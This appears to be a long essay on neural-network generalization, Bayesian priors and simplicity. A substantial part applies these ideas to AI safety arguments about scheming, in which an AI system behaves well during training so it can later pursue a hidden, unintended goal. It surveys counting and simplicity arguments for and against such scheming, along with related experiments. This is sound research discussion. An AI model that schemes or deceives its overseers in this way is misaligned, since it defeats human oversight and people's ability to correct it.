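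They also tested whether a preference designed for images would help with other data. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, turned each column into a pixel, and trained a small convolutional network on these images, which had none of the spatial structure that convolutional filters exploit. The network still predicted well, and a bound based on its compressed size was close to its test error on many of the tables. This is the best evidence that networks and real data share some quite general kind of simplicity.

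### What the bounds leave unexplained

Sterkenburg and colleagues respond that these bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, who developed the compression method, justify this assumption by pointing to the structure in real data sets, but the critics think the assumption is what needs explaining.

The proof of the countable-hypothesis bound supports them, because it doesn't use simplicity. If we gave each of the 1,000 coin-flip functions a prior probability of 1/1,000, one that fit the training data would have the same guarantee as a short program with that prior probability. The bound works because only a few functions can have a high prior probability, whether or not those functions are simple.

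But Wilson's reply is stronger than the critics allow in one respect, because we don't have to assume that a compressible function fits the data. We can train a network, compress it and check. If it fits, the bound needs no further assumption about simplicity. It gives us good reason to trust the network on new data from the same source, but it doesn't explain why such a small compressed network can fit the data.

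No improved bound can avoid this dependence on the data. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that when a model is overparameterized, a bound that uses only the training set and the learned function can't be close to the true error for every data source and every algorithm. Suppose a source has 100 equally likely images, and a network learns a function that fits the labels of 50 of them. Its error over all 100 is zero if it also labels the other 50 correctly, but about 25% if those labels are coin flips. The training set and the function are the same in both cases, so any estimate based only on them must be wrong by about 12.5 percentage points or more in at least one case.

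A bound that also takes account of the training algorithm can do better, but it has limits too. Gastpar and colleagues found that if an algorithm learns some problems well, then under certain conditions no estimate of its error can be accurate for all data sources. They recommend that researchers state which sources or algorithms a bound is meant for, but acknowledge that others may interpret the results differently. Wilson's bounds are consistent with these theorems because they are valid for every source but loose for many. The theorems imply that a tight bound always depends on the particular data or algorithm.

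### Three ways to close the gap

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three possible reasons why a preference for simplicity might suit real data, without endorsing any of them.

Perhaps the world itself is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. This principle would apply everywhere, but it is a very strong assumption. We also can't use the success of neural networks as evidence for it if that success is what we want to explain. And even if the laws of physics are simple, the function from pixels to the label "dog" may not be.

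People may also make data simple when they collect it. Whoever assembles a set of labelled photographs chooses the categories, selects the pictures and standardizes them, which may leave patterns that are easy to find. This seems plausible for CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes and tiny images of uniform size. It is less plausible for language models, because developers take much of the training text from the internet more or less as they find it.

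The third possibility is that simplicity is a good assumption only in some domains. Teney and colleagues, cited by Sterkenburg and colleagues, trace the preference for simple functions to the ReLU units in most networks, and found that it is close to ideal for classifying images but not for other tasks, such as learning from tables. The convolutional network's success on tables of clicks and flights is consistent with this finding. That experiment showed only that the network's preferences are useful for tables, and a different preference might be more useful still.

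Batterman and Woodward offer the most developed local explanation. They argue that natural images have distinctive statistics, including correlations among groups of pixels and patterns that recur at different scales, and that deep networks are good at finding this structure. The compression experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this view, since shuffling the pixels removed the convolutional network's advantage over a fully connected one.

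The local approach is the most promising of the three because researchers can test it by measuring the structure in a kind of data and checking whether networks do worse on data that lacks it. Its drawback is that it doesn't aim for a single principle. Batterman and Woodward leave open whether the same structure exists outside images, and if it doesn't, other kinds of data will need their own explanations.

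### Predicting, describing and explaining

A theory of generalization might predict a network's test error, describe which functions the network prefers, or explain why those preferences suit the data. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, error on a held-out test set predicts error on new data very well but, as Gastpar and colleagues observe, gives little insight into why an algorithm generalizes.

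The Bayesian account has predicted generalization with some success, both in small tanh networks and, using Gaussian-process estimates of marginal likelihood, across many architectures. For large finite networks, though, ordinary validation is more reliable.

The simplicity explanation best describes the preferences of small networks, which researchers have measured and altered directly. Its description of large networks is much rougher and relies on measures such as repetition, file size and the length of arithmetic rules, which may not match what is simple for the network.

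The Bayesian account hasn't explained why these preferences suit real data. True labels have a far higher marginal likelihood than scrambled ones, which shows that the prior suits them, but it would be circular to explain this by saying that they are probable under the prior. To explain the match, we also need to know how data such as photographs, speech or text came to have the structure that the prior favours, and we can't learn that by studying the network's prior.

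## The argument from generalization to a network's goals

Some writers on AI safety use claims about a network's prior to predict what goals an advanced AI system will have. A goal here is an outcome that a system represents internally and chooses its actions to bring about. These writers are mainly concerned about scheming, in which a system behaves well in training to keep a goal that its developers did not intend and pursue it later. A successful schemer and an honest system would behave alike in training, so these writers use the prior to judge which one training is more likely to produce.

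The argument has five premises:

1. Among the solutions that fit the training data, training selects roughly in proportion to their weight in the prior.
2. Networks generalize well, which shows that this prior favours simple solutions.
3. Several different goals would produce equally good behaviour in training.
4. The relative probability of these goals after training is therefore the ratio of their prior weights.
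5. One kind of goal is simpler than the others, or takes up more of the prior.

The conclusion is that a trained system probably has a goal of that kind. Optimists and pessimists can both use the argument, because the favoured goal in the fifth premise could be intended or unintended.

### Counting schemers

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses a pessimistic version of the argument, based on the number of possible goals. Training rewards a system for what happens within an episode, such as one game or one conversation. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward, but a schemer can have almost any goal that lies beyond the episode, because behaving well for now would help it achieve nearly all of them. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn a high reward, and other things being equal, we should expect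 training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward. He believes scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is some reason to think that training avoids these outcomes. He admits that this reasoning isn't especially principled.

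We can write the strict version as a comparison of marginal likelihoods. If S stands for good behaviour throughout training, Bayes' rule gives

P(schemer|S) / P(non-schemer|S) = [P(schemer) / P(non-schemer)] × [P(S|schemer) / P(S|non-schemer)]

P(S|schemer) is close to 1 if almost any long-term goal leads to good behaviour in training. P(S|non-schemer) is small if few other goals do. If one non-schemer goal in a million leads to good behaviour, and all non-schemer goals have equal weight, the ratio of P(S|schemer) to P(S|non-schemer) is about a million to one in favour of schemers.

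The strict argument barely addresses the other ratio, the probability of schemers relative to non-schemers before training. A schemer has to understand its own training and work out when to behave well, and a random network is extremely unlikely to do either. If schemers start out a billion times less probable than non-schemers, they remain a thousand times less probable after training.

### The same count applied to overfitting

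Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. There are more ways to overfit than to generalize, because a network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. By this reasoning, we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

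Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of possible functions has about 430 million digits. The training set contained only 992 problems, and the number of functions that answer all of them correctly still has about 430 million digits. Their software couldn't calculate what share of these functions also gets more than half of the other problems right. A rough estimate is one in a number with 185 million digits. Yet the trained network did generalize to new problems.

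Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent functions that overfit. Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training from nearby settings reached 98.5% test accuracy.

This refutes any counting argument that gives every function equal weight, as model F did in the twelve-input example. Belrose and Pope go further and reject the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour one. They object that its answers depend on how we divide up the possibilities. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but that figure doesn't follow from their criticism. As Matthew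 Barnett pointed out in a comment on the essay, developers might accidentally reward scheming in training, and the failure of a counting argument doesn't make that less likely.

A May 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the problem with indifference. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random chord. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from the whole disk. Each method spreads probability evenly over something, but we can't say which answer is right until we know how the chord is drawn. Similarly, the share of goals that are dangerous depends on how we describe the space of goals.

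A commenter replied that under almost any reasonable description, friendly goals make up a tiny share of the possibilities. The post's author answered that perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs. The author still thinks such counts provide some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the less the counts reflect how developers actually train systems.

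### Does the failure carry over to goals?

Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope with an analogy. Suppose Bob ate at a restaurant on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it seems reasonable to give a high probability to his having eaten at a Chinese restaurant. Now we learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the cinema, but Carlsmith doubts that this should change our view of the restaurant much.

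The absence of overfitting shows that training strongly favours some functions over others, but not that it disfavours schemers. To show that, Carlsmith argues, we would need to identify a property that training favours and that schemers lack. Behaving similarly on training and test data may not be such a property, since a schemer pursues the same goal in both. If the property is simplicity, we have to ask whether schemers are simpler.

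But the example also gives a reason to trust counts less. Once we know that Bob's tastes can outweigh a ten-to-one difference in leisure options, the number of Chinese restaurants is weaker evidence about where he ate. In neural networks, the known inductive biases outweigh differences far larger than ten to one.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who has written about how likely scheming is, commented that Belrose and Pope had made a basic mathematical mistake. Hubinger argued that one should count algorithms rather than the functions they compute, using a prior that correctly predicts generalization. Hubinger's example is a data set of points on a straight line. Only one function continues the line, and many functions memorize the points. But many programs also continue the line, because a short program leaves room for extra bits that do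 nothing.

Suppose that every program is 1,000 bits long. The instructions for continuing the line take 100 bits, and the computer ignores the other 900, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs continue the line. The instructions for memorizing the points take 200 bits, and the computer uses the other 800 as arbitrary values for new points, so 2⁸⁰⁰ programs memorize. Each memorizing program may compute a different function, while all the programs that continue the line compute the same one. But 2¹⁰⁰ times as many programs continue the line as memorize, so a random program that fits the points will almost certainly continue the line.

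Steven Byrnes applied this to goals in a later discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Writing "the goal is" takes fewer bits than writing "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever bits come next can supply the rest of a schemer's goal. The counting argument and the simplicity argument then describe the same prior.

We can turn this into a formula. Suppose that an honest program and a schemer share all their knowledge and planning ability. The honest program needs g bits to specify the intended goal. The schemer can accept any goal, but needs e bits for the extra reasoning that scheming requires. The ratio of schemers to honest programs is then

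2^(g − e)

If g is 50 and e is 30, schemers are about a million times more common, and if the two values are swapped, they are about a million times rarer. The huge number of possible goals affects the result only through g, the number of bits a schemer can leave unspecified.

| What we count | Prediction for ordinary generalization | Prediction for goals |
|---|---|---|
| Functions, with equal weight | Almost every network overfits, which is false | Almost every system that does well in training is a schemer |
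| Programs of a fixed length, with equal weight | The shortest instructions that fit the data usually win | Depends on whether g or e is larger |
| Parameter settings, weighted by the distribution of initial weights | Simple functions often win, at least in small networks | Unknown |

Belrose replied that training adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through computer programs of varying length. Hubinger said that program length was only a convenient illustration and is badly inaccurate about networks in some ways. Hubinger would be happy to count parameter settings instead, but doesn't think anyone understands them well enough to do so effectively.

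Belrose then suggested using the Gaussian process that a very wide network approaches, because researchers can calculate with it. Hubinger welcomed the idea but noted that such a prior is hard to connect to a property like deception. Another difficulty is that a Gaussian process assigns probabilities only to a network's outputs, so researchers can use it to calculate how probable a set of labels is, but not to determine which algorithm produced them.

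Hubinger is right that the failure of a uniform count over functions doesn't discredit every prior. But we need a prior over the algorithms that real networks implement, and no one has calculated it. The formula above shows what the disagreement depends on, but we can't use it to settle the disagreement without that prior.

### Which prior does good generalization support?

According to the second premise, good generalization is evidence of a preference for simplicity. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that the prior favours functions that predict well on inputs like those in the test set.

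Model M from the twelve-input example favours the two constant functions. Suppose we change it to favour instead the function that outputs "yes" on the first eleven inputs and "no" on the twelfth, along with the opposite function. After ten "yes" labels, M and this variant have the same marginal likelihood, and both predict "yes" for the eleventh input with 99.9% probability. For the twelfth, M predicts "yes" and the variant predicts "no", each with 99.9% probability. If the twelfth input is off-distribution and so never appears in the test set, we can't tell from perfect test accuracy which prior the network has.

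The functions M favours are simpler to describe in ordinary language, but simplicity depends on the language, and a network's inductive biases may differ from ours. We would need other evidence to show that a network extends patterns to unfamiliar inputs as we would.

The prior may also change during training. The experiments that support the first premise mostly used small networks that started from random weights. Developers of language models first train a model to predict text, and then often use reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. Many of them add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Belrose and Pope note that this procedure amounts to Bayesian inference. If the penalty has strength β, the ideal result is

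new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

Two responses that earn the same reward therefore keep the relative probability they had in the original model. This resembles the fourth premise, but the prior is now a distribution over responses that the model learned largely from human writing. It reflects what people write as well as whatever the random initial weights made likely. If training texts often describe helpful assistants, this prior may favour helpful behaviour even if helpfulness takes many bits to define. It could also favour scheming in situations where the texts describe scheming.

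Carlsmith also points out that counting and simplicity arguments leave out the path of training. A system might acquire an unintended goal early, while it is still too limited to scheme, and begin to scheme once it understands its situation. We couldn't tell from the final prior ratio whether that had happened.

### Goals that agree throughout training

If two goals produce the same training behaviour, the fourth premise follows from Bayes' rule. In model M, "always yes" has a prior probability of 1/4 + 1/8,192, while "yes on the first ten inputs and no on the last two" has a prior probability of 1/8,192. The prior odds are 2,049 to 1 in favour of "always yes", and they stay the same after the first ten inputs are labelled "yes". Any other labels for those inputs would rule out both functions, so no data about them can change the odds.

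Test results also do little to distinguish goals that lead to different acts only in rare situations. If two goals lead to different acts on one input in a million, their error rates differ by at most 0.0001 percentage points. A test on 10,000 random inputs has only a 1% chance of including a case where they differ.

A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* used the example of a biased coin to object to counting arguments. If the coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. This is a good reply to anyone who counts hypotheses without considering the data. It doesn't answer the case for schemers, because tosses distinguish between biases, whereas a schemer's training behaviour is supposed to match an honest system's. Byrnes argues more generally that nearly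 any goal fits the training data if the system pursues it by scheming.

Byrnes concedes that this depends on the system being able to scheme. If it can't understand its situation well enough to do so, most unintended goals will lead to worse behaviour in training, and the data will count against them. Byrnes accepts that counting then provides negligible evidence for disaster.

The fourth premise requires even a capable schemer to match the honest system's training loss almost exactly, and more closely as the data grow. Suppose the schemer's average loss is higher by 0.00005 nats per example, perhaps because it occasionally misjudges whether it is in training. Over a million examples, the difference adds up to 50 nats, which in an exact Bayesian update would lower the schemer's odds by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. That would more than cancel a prior advantage of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Ordinary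 training may not be sensitive to such small differences, but then it doesn't follow the posterior closely enough for exact prior ratios to be reliable.

### Functions, algorithms and goals

A function specifies an output for every input, while an algorithm is a way of calculating those outputs. A network could determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones by counting them and checking whether the total is odd, or by switching between "odd" and "even" each time it reads a one. Both algorithms compute the same function. The function's prior probability is the total prior probability of all the parameter settings that compute it, by whatever method, so we can't infer from it which algorithm a particular network uses.

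This might seem unimportant, since networks that behave identically on every possible input are equally safe. Belrose and Pope argue that a system's goal can't change without changing its behaviour in some possible situation. On that view, different goals correspond to different functions if we define the functions over all possible inputs, so the prior ratio between those functions would be enough.

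Researchers have never measured a function prior of that kind. Their experiments compare networks only on a finite set of inputs, such as the training images and 100 test images. A schemer and an honest system would give the same outputs on all of these, so the experiments would count them as a single function. The measured prior could show that this shared behaviour is a thousand times more probable than some alternative, but not how that probability divides between the honest system and the schemer. Most of the experimental support for the within-model claim therefore isn't direct evidence about the ratio on which the argument depends.

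A trained network also may not have a goal in the required sense. Carlsmith describes a common picture in which a system has a "goal slot", whose contents one could change without changing the rest of the system. Belrose and Pope think that training is unlikely to produce such a slot, because keeping a system ready to pursue any possible goal takes a lot of resources. They prefer to treat goals as summaries of behaviour.

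They give the example of a hospital planning system. A language model proposes many plans, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. One could say that the system's internal goal is to avoid lawsuits. But if it considered enough plans, it would probably choose one that exploited a flaw in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It would be unlikely to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, because nothing in the classifier's training would give such a plan an especially low score.

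The example shows that we can't infer a system's behaviour from a component we have labelled as its goal, but capable systems may still have goals in a stronger sense. Carlsmith replies that people who buy a flight to New York because they want to go there have a representation of that aim, which helps explain what they do. If an AI system plans in the same way, it can scheme even if it has no neatly separate component for its goal. But the g bits in the formula would then be much harder to define, since the goal might not be separable from the reasoning that serves it.

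### Is an unintended goal simpler?

The fifth premise must use "simple" in the same sense as the second. Carlsmith distinguishes several senses. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in an ordinary programming language. Carlsmith prefers to measure it by the number of parameters that the network uses for the algorithm. In a third sense, a solution is simple whenever it has a high prior probability.

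The third definition makes the two premises match, but calling a schemer simpler would then only mean that it is more probable before training, which is what the argument is supposed to establish. Belrose and Pope make the same objection. With the other definitions, the fifth premise is a substantive claim, but experiments haven't connected it to the second premise. For example, researchers measured the simplicity of functions by how repetitive a string of 128 outputs was. A preference for repetitive outputs doesn't show whether a network would favour a goal that takes few parameters to represent.

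Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. A model with a trillion parameters might use at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, which is about a million parameters per concept. Leaving one out would save about a millionth of the model's parameters. A schemer would save even less, because it would have to represent honesty anyway to imitate it. The goals might still differ in how many parameters they need to point to a concept the model already has. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, the intended goal would need at most about 50 extra parameters out of a trillion.

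Carlsmith concludes that the advantage is probably very small. That is reasonable if simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other uses, the explanation he finds most convincing. But if prior probability halves with every added bit, a goal that is 50 bits simpler is favored by about 10¹⁵ to 1. The same difference in complexity can therefore be negligible or decisive, depending on how steeply the prior falls.

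For functions, the bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived does not determine this rate, because its exponent multiplies complexity by a constant, a, that depends on the network. Fifty extra bits of complexity lower the bound by a factor of 10¹⁵ if a is 1, but only by a factor of about 1.4 if a is 0.01. No one has measured a comparable rate for goals.

The intended goal may also be simple. Developers could train a system to collect gold coins within an episode, or to predict the next word. Carlsmith cites work by Hubinger and others suggesting that minimizing prediction error is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. Writers who expect scheming often assume instead that developers want a system to follow human values, which are hard to describe.

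Assuming a strong preference for simple goals also leads to strange predictions. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a system trained only to collect gold coins might try to maximize hydrogen instead. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and expects that a schemer's goal would more likely be related to its training. Perhaps concepts that matter in training become easier for a network to use as goals. If so, the intended goal should also become easier to adopt, since it matters a great deal in training.

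Scheming requires extra reasoning, which counts against schemers. Carlsmith thinks this probably matters more than any advantage from a simpler goal, which would make e larger than g in the formula. Byrnes replies that a system capable enough to worry about must already be able to plan and deceive, so training has already produced some of the abilities that scheming needs. Byrnes still accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story. A prior that penalizes long calculations would therefore favour honesty, though perhaps only slightly.

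Belrose and Pope also argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. This evidence is relevant but not decisive, because language models already change their answers completely when someone adds the word "not" to a question. Networks can learn abrupt changes that training rewards, so the preference would matter most if a schemer's change of behaviour were unconnected to anything else the network had learned. If the change resulted from the same planning ability the system used in training, the network might not need to learn a separate abrupt rule.

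### Which criticisms of marginal likelihood apply

Marginal likelihood can rank architectures wrongly, and the Laplace approximation can make the ranking worse. These failures count against the between-model claim, but the argument about goals depends on the within-model claim, because it compares solutions that a single network could learn. The marginal likelihood cancels out of that comparison, so an estimate of it could be wrong by thousands of nats without changing the odds between two solutions.

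The choice of prior does affect the argument, particularly in its counting form. The earlier odds of a million to one came from assuming that one non-schemer goal in a million leads to good training behaviour. If we remove 999,000 of the failing goals from each million but keep the same total prior probability for non-schemers, the odds drop to a thousand to one, although we haven't changed the network, its training or any goal that could survive training. The widest prior for the unknown mean lowered the marginal likelihood in much the same way, while hardly changing the predictions.

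If we used the conditional marginal likelihood instead, the early training data would eliminate the non-schemer goals that lead to bad behaviour before any scoring began. The remaining non-schemers and the schemers would then predict good behaviour equally well in the rest of training, so they would score the same and the million-to-one advantage would disappear from the comparison. Later training data could separate them only if a schemer sometimes behaved differently during training.

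## Experiments on which of several fitting solutions a network learns

Although nobody has measured the prior probability of a goal, researchers have studied simpler cases in which several solutions fit the training data but behave differently on other inputs. If the argument from generalization to goals is sound, a prior measured before training should predict which of these solutions a network learns. Few experiments test this directly, because most measure the network only after training.

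### Directions the data leave undetermined

Some pixels near the edges of MNIST's images of handwritten digits are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. A fully connected network multiplies the first-layer weights for these pixels by zero, so the weights have no effect on its predictions for those images. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that if the prior treats such a weight as independent of the others, its posterior is identical to its prior. A network sampled from the posterior therefore has a value for this weight drawn at random from the prior, however many digits are in the training set.

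The random values have no effect on clean test images, because the same pixels are black there. But if noise brightens the edges of an image, every first-layer unit receives a random extra input. If 100 of these pixels rise to 0.5 and their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the extra input has a standard deviation of 0.5.

The same thing happens whenever the training inputs don't vary in some direction, for example because two pixels always add up to the same value. For the part of the weights that responds to that direction, the posterior is the same as the prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights searches for the single most probable setting, in which this part is zero, so the network ignores new variation in that direction. Both solutions fit the training data equally well.

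Izmailov and colleagues sampled networks by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which approximates the posterior closely but takes a lot of computation. They averaged the predictions of the sampled networks, and for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, this Bayesian average beat ordinary training by more than 5 percentage points on clean images. On heavily pixelated images, it was right 44% of the time, and ordinary training 69%. They also added noise to MNIST images, either along the 50 directions in which the training images vary most or along the 50 in which they vary least. The two methods were about equally robust to the first kind of noise, but only the Bayesian average was sensitive to the second, as the theory predicts.

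Here, a prior known in advance correctly predicted off-distribution behaviour. The experiment measured classification accuracy, which doesn't involve a goal. The result applies more to posterior sampling than to ordinary training, although Izmailov and colleagues note that without a penalty on large weights, gradient descent leaves weights that the training data don't determine at their random initial values.

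Marginal likelihood can't help choose a prior for these weights. Their Occam factor is 1, so changing their prior alters the predictions for noisy images but not the marginal likelihood. Izmailov and colleagues instead proposed giving the first-layer weights a small prior variance in directions where the training inputs vary little. This made the Bayesian average more robust, especially to noise, but it still did worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. Wilson described the poor results on such altered images as a surprise in his talk *When Bayesian Orthodoxy Can Go Wrong*.

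The weights for a permanently black pixel only process that pixel. But most of a network's weights affect its outputs on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the training data constrain them, and it is much harder to work out what the prior implies for unfamiliar inputs.

### Image cues

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, drew attention to the general problem of underspecified training procedures, meaning those that can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They studied outcomes, so they left open which of these models a given network would tend to learn.

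In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on simple images in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. Every object in one class might be a small red square, and every object in another a large blue ellipse. They then tested the networks on new combinations, such as a small blue ellipse. With three classes, a network that relies only on colour scores 100% when the test labels are based on colour and 33.3% when they are based on any other feature. A fully connected network and a vision transformer came very close to these scores. A residual network also preferred colour, but less exclusively.

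To estimate the complexity of each cue, the researchers trained residual networks of different widths on that cue alone and recorded the smallest network that reached a training error below 1%. They also took networks that already relied on a given cue, shifted their parameters by increasing amounts, and retrained them on the ambiguous images. They judged the size of a cue's "basin of attraction" by how far they could shift a network's parameters and still have it rely on that cue after retraining.

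| Cue, in the residual network's order of preference | Parameters needed to learn it | Rank by size of basin |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 |

The complexity estimates match the order of preference exactly, though four cues have only 24 possible orders, so the match could be due to chance. But the same researchers found a similarly consistent preference with photographs of faces, where networks favoured ethnicity over gender and gender over age.

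These experiments measured which cues networks learned, along with two proxies for a prior: parameter counts and basin sizes. Neither proxy measures the prior directly, because the parameter counts show how large a network must be for gradient training to learn a cue, and the basins also depend on the optimizer. Scimeca and colleagues connect complexity to prior probability through an upper bound from Dingle, Camargo and Louis, which doesn't determine how common a simple function is. The results concern classifiers' preferences for cues such as colour, which are not goals.

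### Grammatical rules

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) scores the competing solutions with an explicit prior. Small transformers learned from artificial English sentences that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a linear rule. Under the hierarchical rule, a verb agrees with its subject, while under the linear rule it agrees with the most recent noun. Both rules give "the walrus near the dog sings". For "the walrus near the dogs", the hierarchical rule gives "sings" and the linear rule gives "sing".

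The researchers wrote a grammar for each rule and gave it a lower prior probability the more symbols and production rules it needed. They scored each grammar by multiplying this prior by the probability the grammar gave to the training sentences. For a training set with 120 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar scored highest of all those compared. It needed 38 production rules, while the linear grammar needed 63. Transformers trained as language models on these sentences also mostly followed the hierarchical rule. For a training set with only 12 sentence types, the highest-scoring grammar was a crude one that lets any kind of word follow any other.

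This prior favours the rule that the transformers learned, but the researchers took it from earlier work by Perfors and colleagues and did not measure it in random transformers. The match shows that a reasonable human definition of simplicity can favour the same rule that a network learns, which is weaker evidence than a prediction from the network's own prior.

Another experiment in the paper shows that even a measured network prior might not be enough. The task was to turn statements into questions, again with training examples that fitted both rules. Language-model training, which scores the prediction of every word in the statement and the question, led to 76% accuracy on examples that only the hierarchical rule gets right. No other training objective tested did as well, even when the researchers varied the size of the network. One alternative used the same type of network and the same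 text but counted only the words of the question towards the loss, and its best average accuracy was 60%.

A prior over that network's parameters would have been the same under both objectives. Bayes' rule can still explain the difference, because two rules that predict the question equally well may not fit the whole text equally well. Predicting which rule the network learns would require knowing both the prior and exactly which outputs the training objective scores.

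The paper also casts doubt on the assumption that a network learns one solution or the other. Partway through training, one network followed the hierarchical rule on 30% of the test examples. Removing some of its attention heads left a smaller network that always followed the hierarchical rule, and removing a different set left one that always followed the linear rule. The original training set had 100,000 examples. When the researchers added 10,000 more that only the hierarchical rule fits, they could no longer find a part of the network that followed the linear rule.

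### Memorizing or generalizing

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, came closer to a numerical prediction. In one of their tasks, a transformer sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next one. It could memorize the training urns and work out which one the balls came from, or it could generalize by estimating the urn's colour proportions from the balls drawn so far. If the training urns were 10% or 90% red and a new urn has produced 70 red balls in 100 draws, memorizing gives a 90% probability that the next ball is red, while generalizing gives about 70%.

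Transformers trained on few urns memorized, and those trained on many urns generalized. With an intermediate number of urns, they generalized at first and memorized after longer training. Wurgaft and colleagues modelled this with a Bayesian formula that weighs each strategy's loss on the training data against its complexity. The formula predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly without using their weights, even under conditions the researchers had not used to fit it.

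However, the researchers fitted the formula's three free parameters to the transformers' behaviour, so they partly inferred the strength of the preference for simplicity from outcomes. The strategies are also ways of predicting a sequence, not goals. Anyone applying the same method to goals would first need examples of systems that had adopted each goal.

### The volume of a trained network's behaviour

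A more direct approach is to estimate how much of parameter space produces a given behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network and estimate the probability that random initial weights would fall in the region around it where behaviour is nearly the same:

1. Choose a random direction in parameter space.
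2. Move away from the trained weights in that direction until the outputs differ from the original ones by an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats.
3. Record the distance r.
4. Repeat for many directions, and average rⁿ, where n is the number of parameters, with a correction for the density of the initial weights.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000. The calculation is extremely sensitive to error because the model has so many parameters. In a network with 3.4 million parameters, underestimating distances by 1% makes the volume too small by a factor of about 10^14,800. A few very long directions contain most of the volume, and random sampling nearly always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this problem by sampling flatter directions more often, but they still treat the result as a lower bound.

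They compared two image classifiers of this size, both trained on CIFAR-10. One was "poisoned", meaning that its training also rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. It fitted the training data but generalized worse, and its estimated volume was smaller. Its volume was also smaller when they measured behaviour only on training images, where the two networks were hard to tell apart, so volume estimates may help detect hidden differences between networks. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume, probably because it had learned less.

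The result supports the volume hypothesis, which is that networks generalize mainly because good solutions take up more of parameter space than bad ones. But Scherlis and Belrose measured each volume after training, so they had to produce the bad solution first, and they measured the region around only one network of each kind. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that the volume around each solution can be small if many separate solutions generalize about equally well. The ratio of two local volumes therefore doesn't give the prior odds of the two behaviours.

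Scherlis and Belrose also show what else a prediction would need. For two regions A and B with low training loss,

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density in A / density in B]

P is the probability that training ends in a region, and density is P divided by the region's volume. If training sampled from the posterior, two regions with the same loss would have the same density, so their probabilities would differ only because of their volumes. The experiments didn't measure density. The researchers hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming, but none of the networks they tested had goals.

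### Volumes measured without training

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, measured volume independently of any trained network. Every weight in their networks was either 1 or −1, so volume was a count of networks. They explored the networks with a random walk that avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. They then estimated how many networks have each combination from how much avoidance was needed for the walk to visit all combinations equally often.

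They then found the most common test accuracy among networks that fitted every training image, which is the accuracy to expect from drawing random networks until one fits. The table compares this accuracy with that of the same architecture trained by stochastic gradient descent.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
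| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 31.7% | 56.3% |
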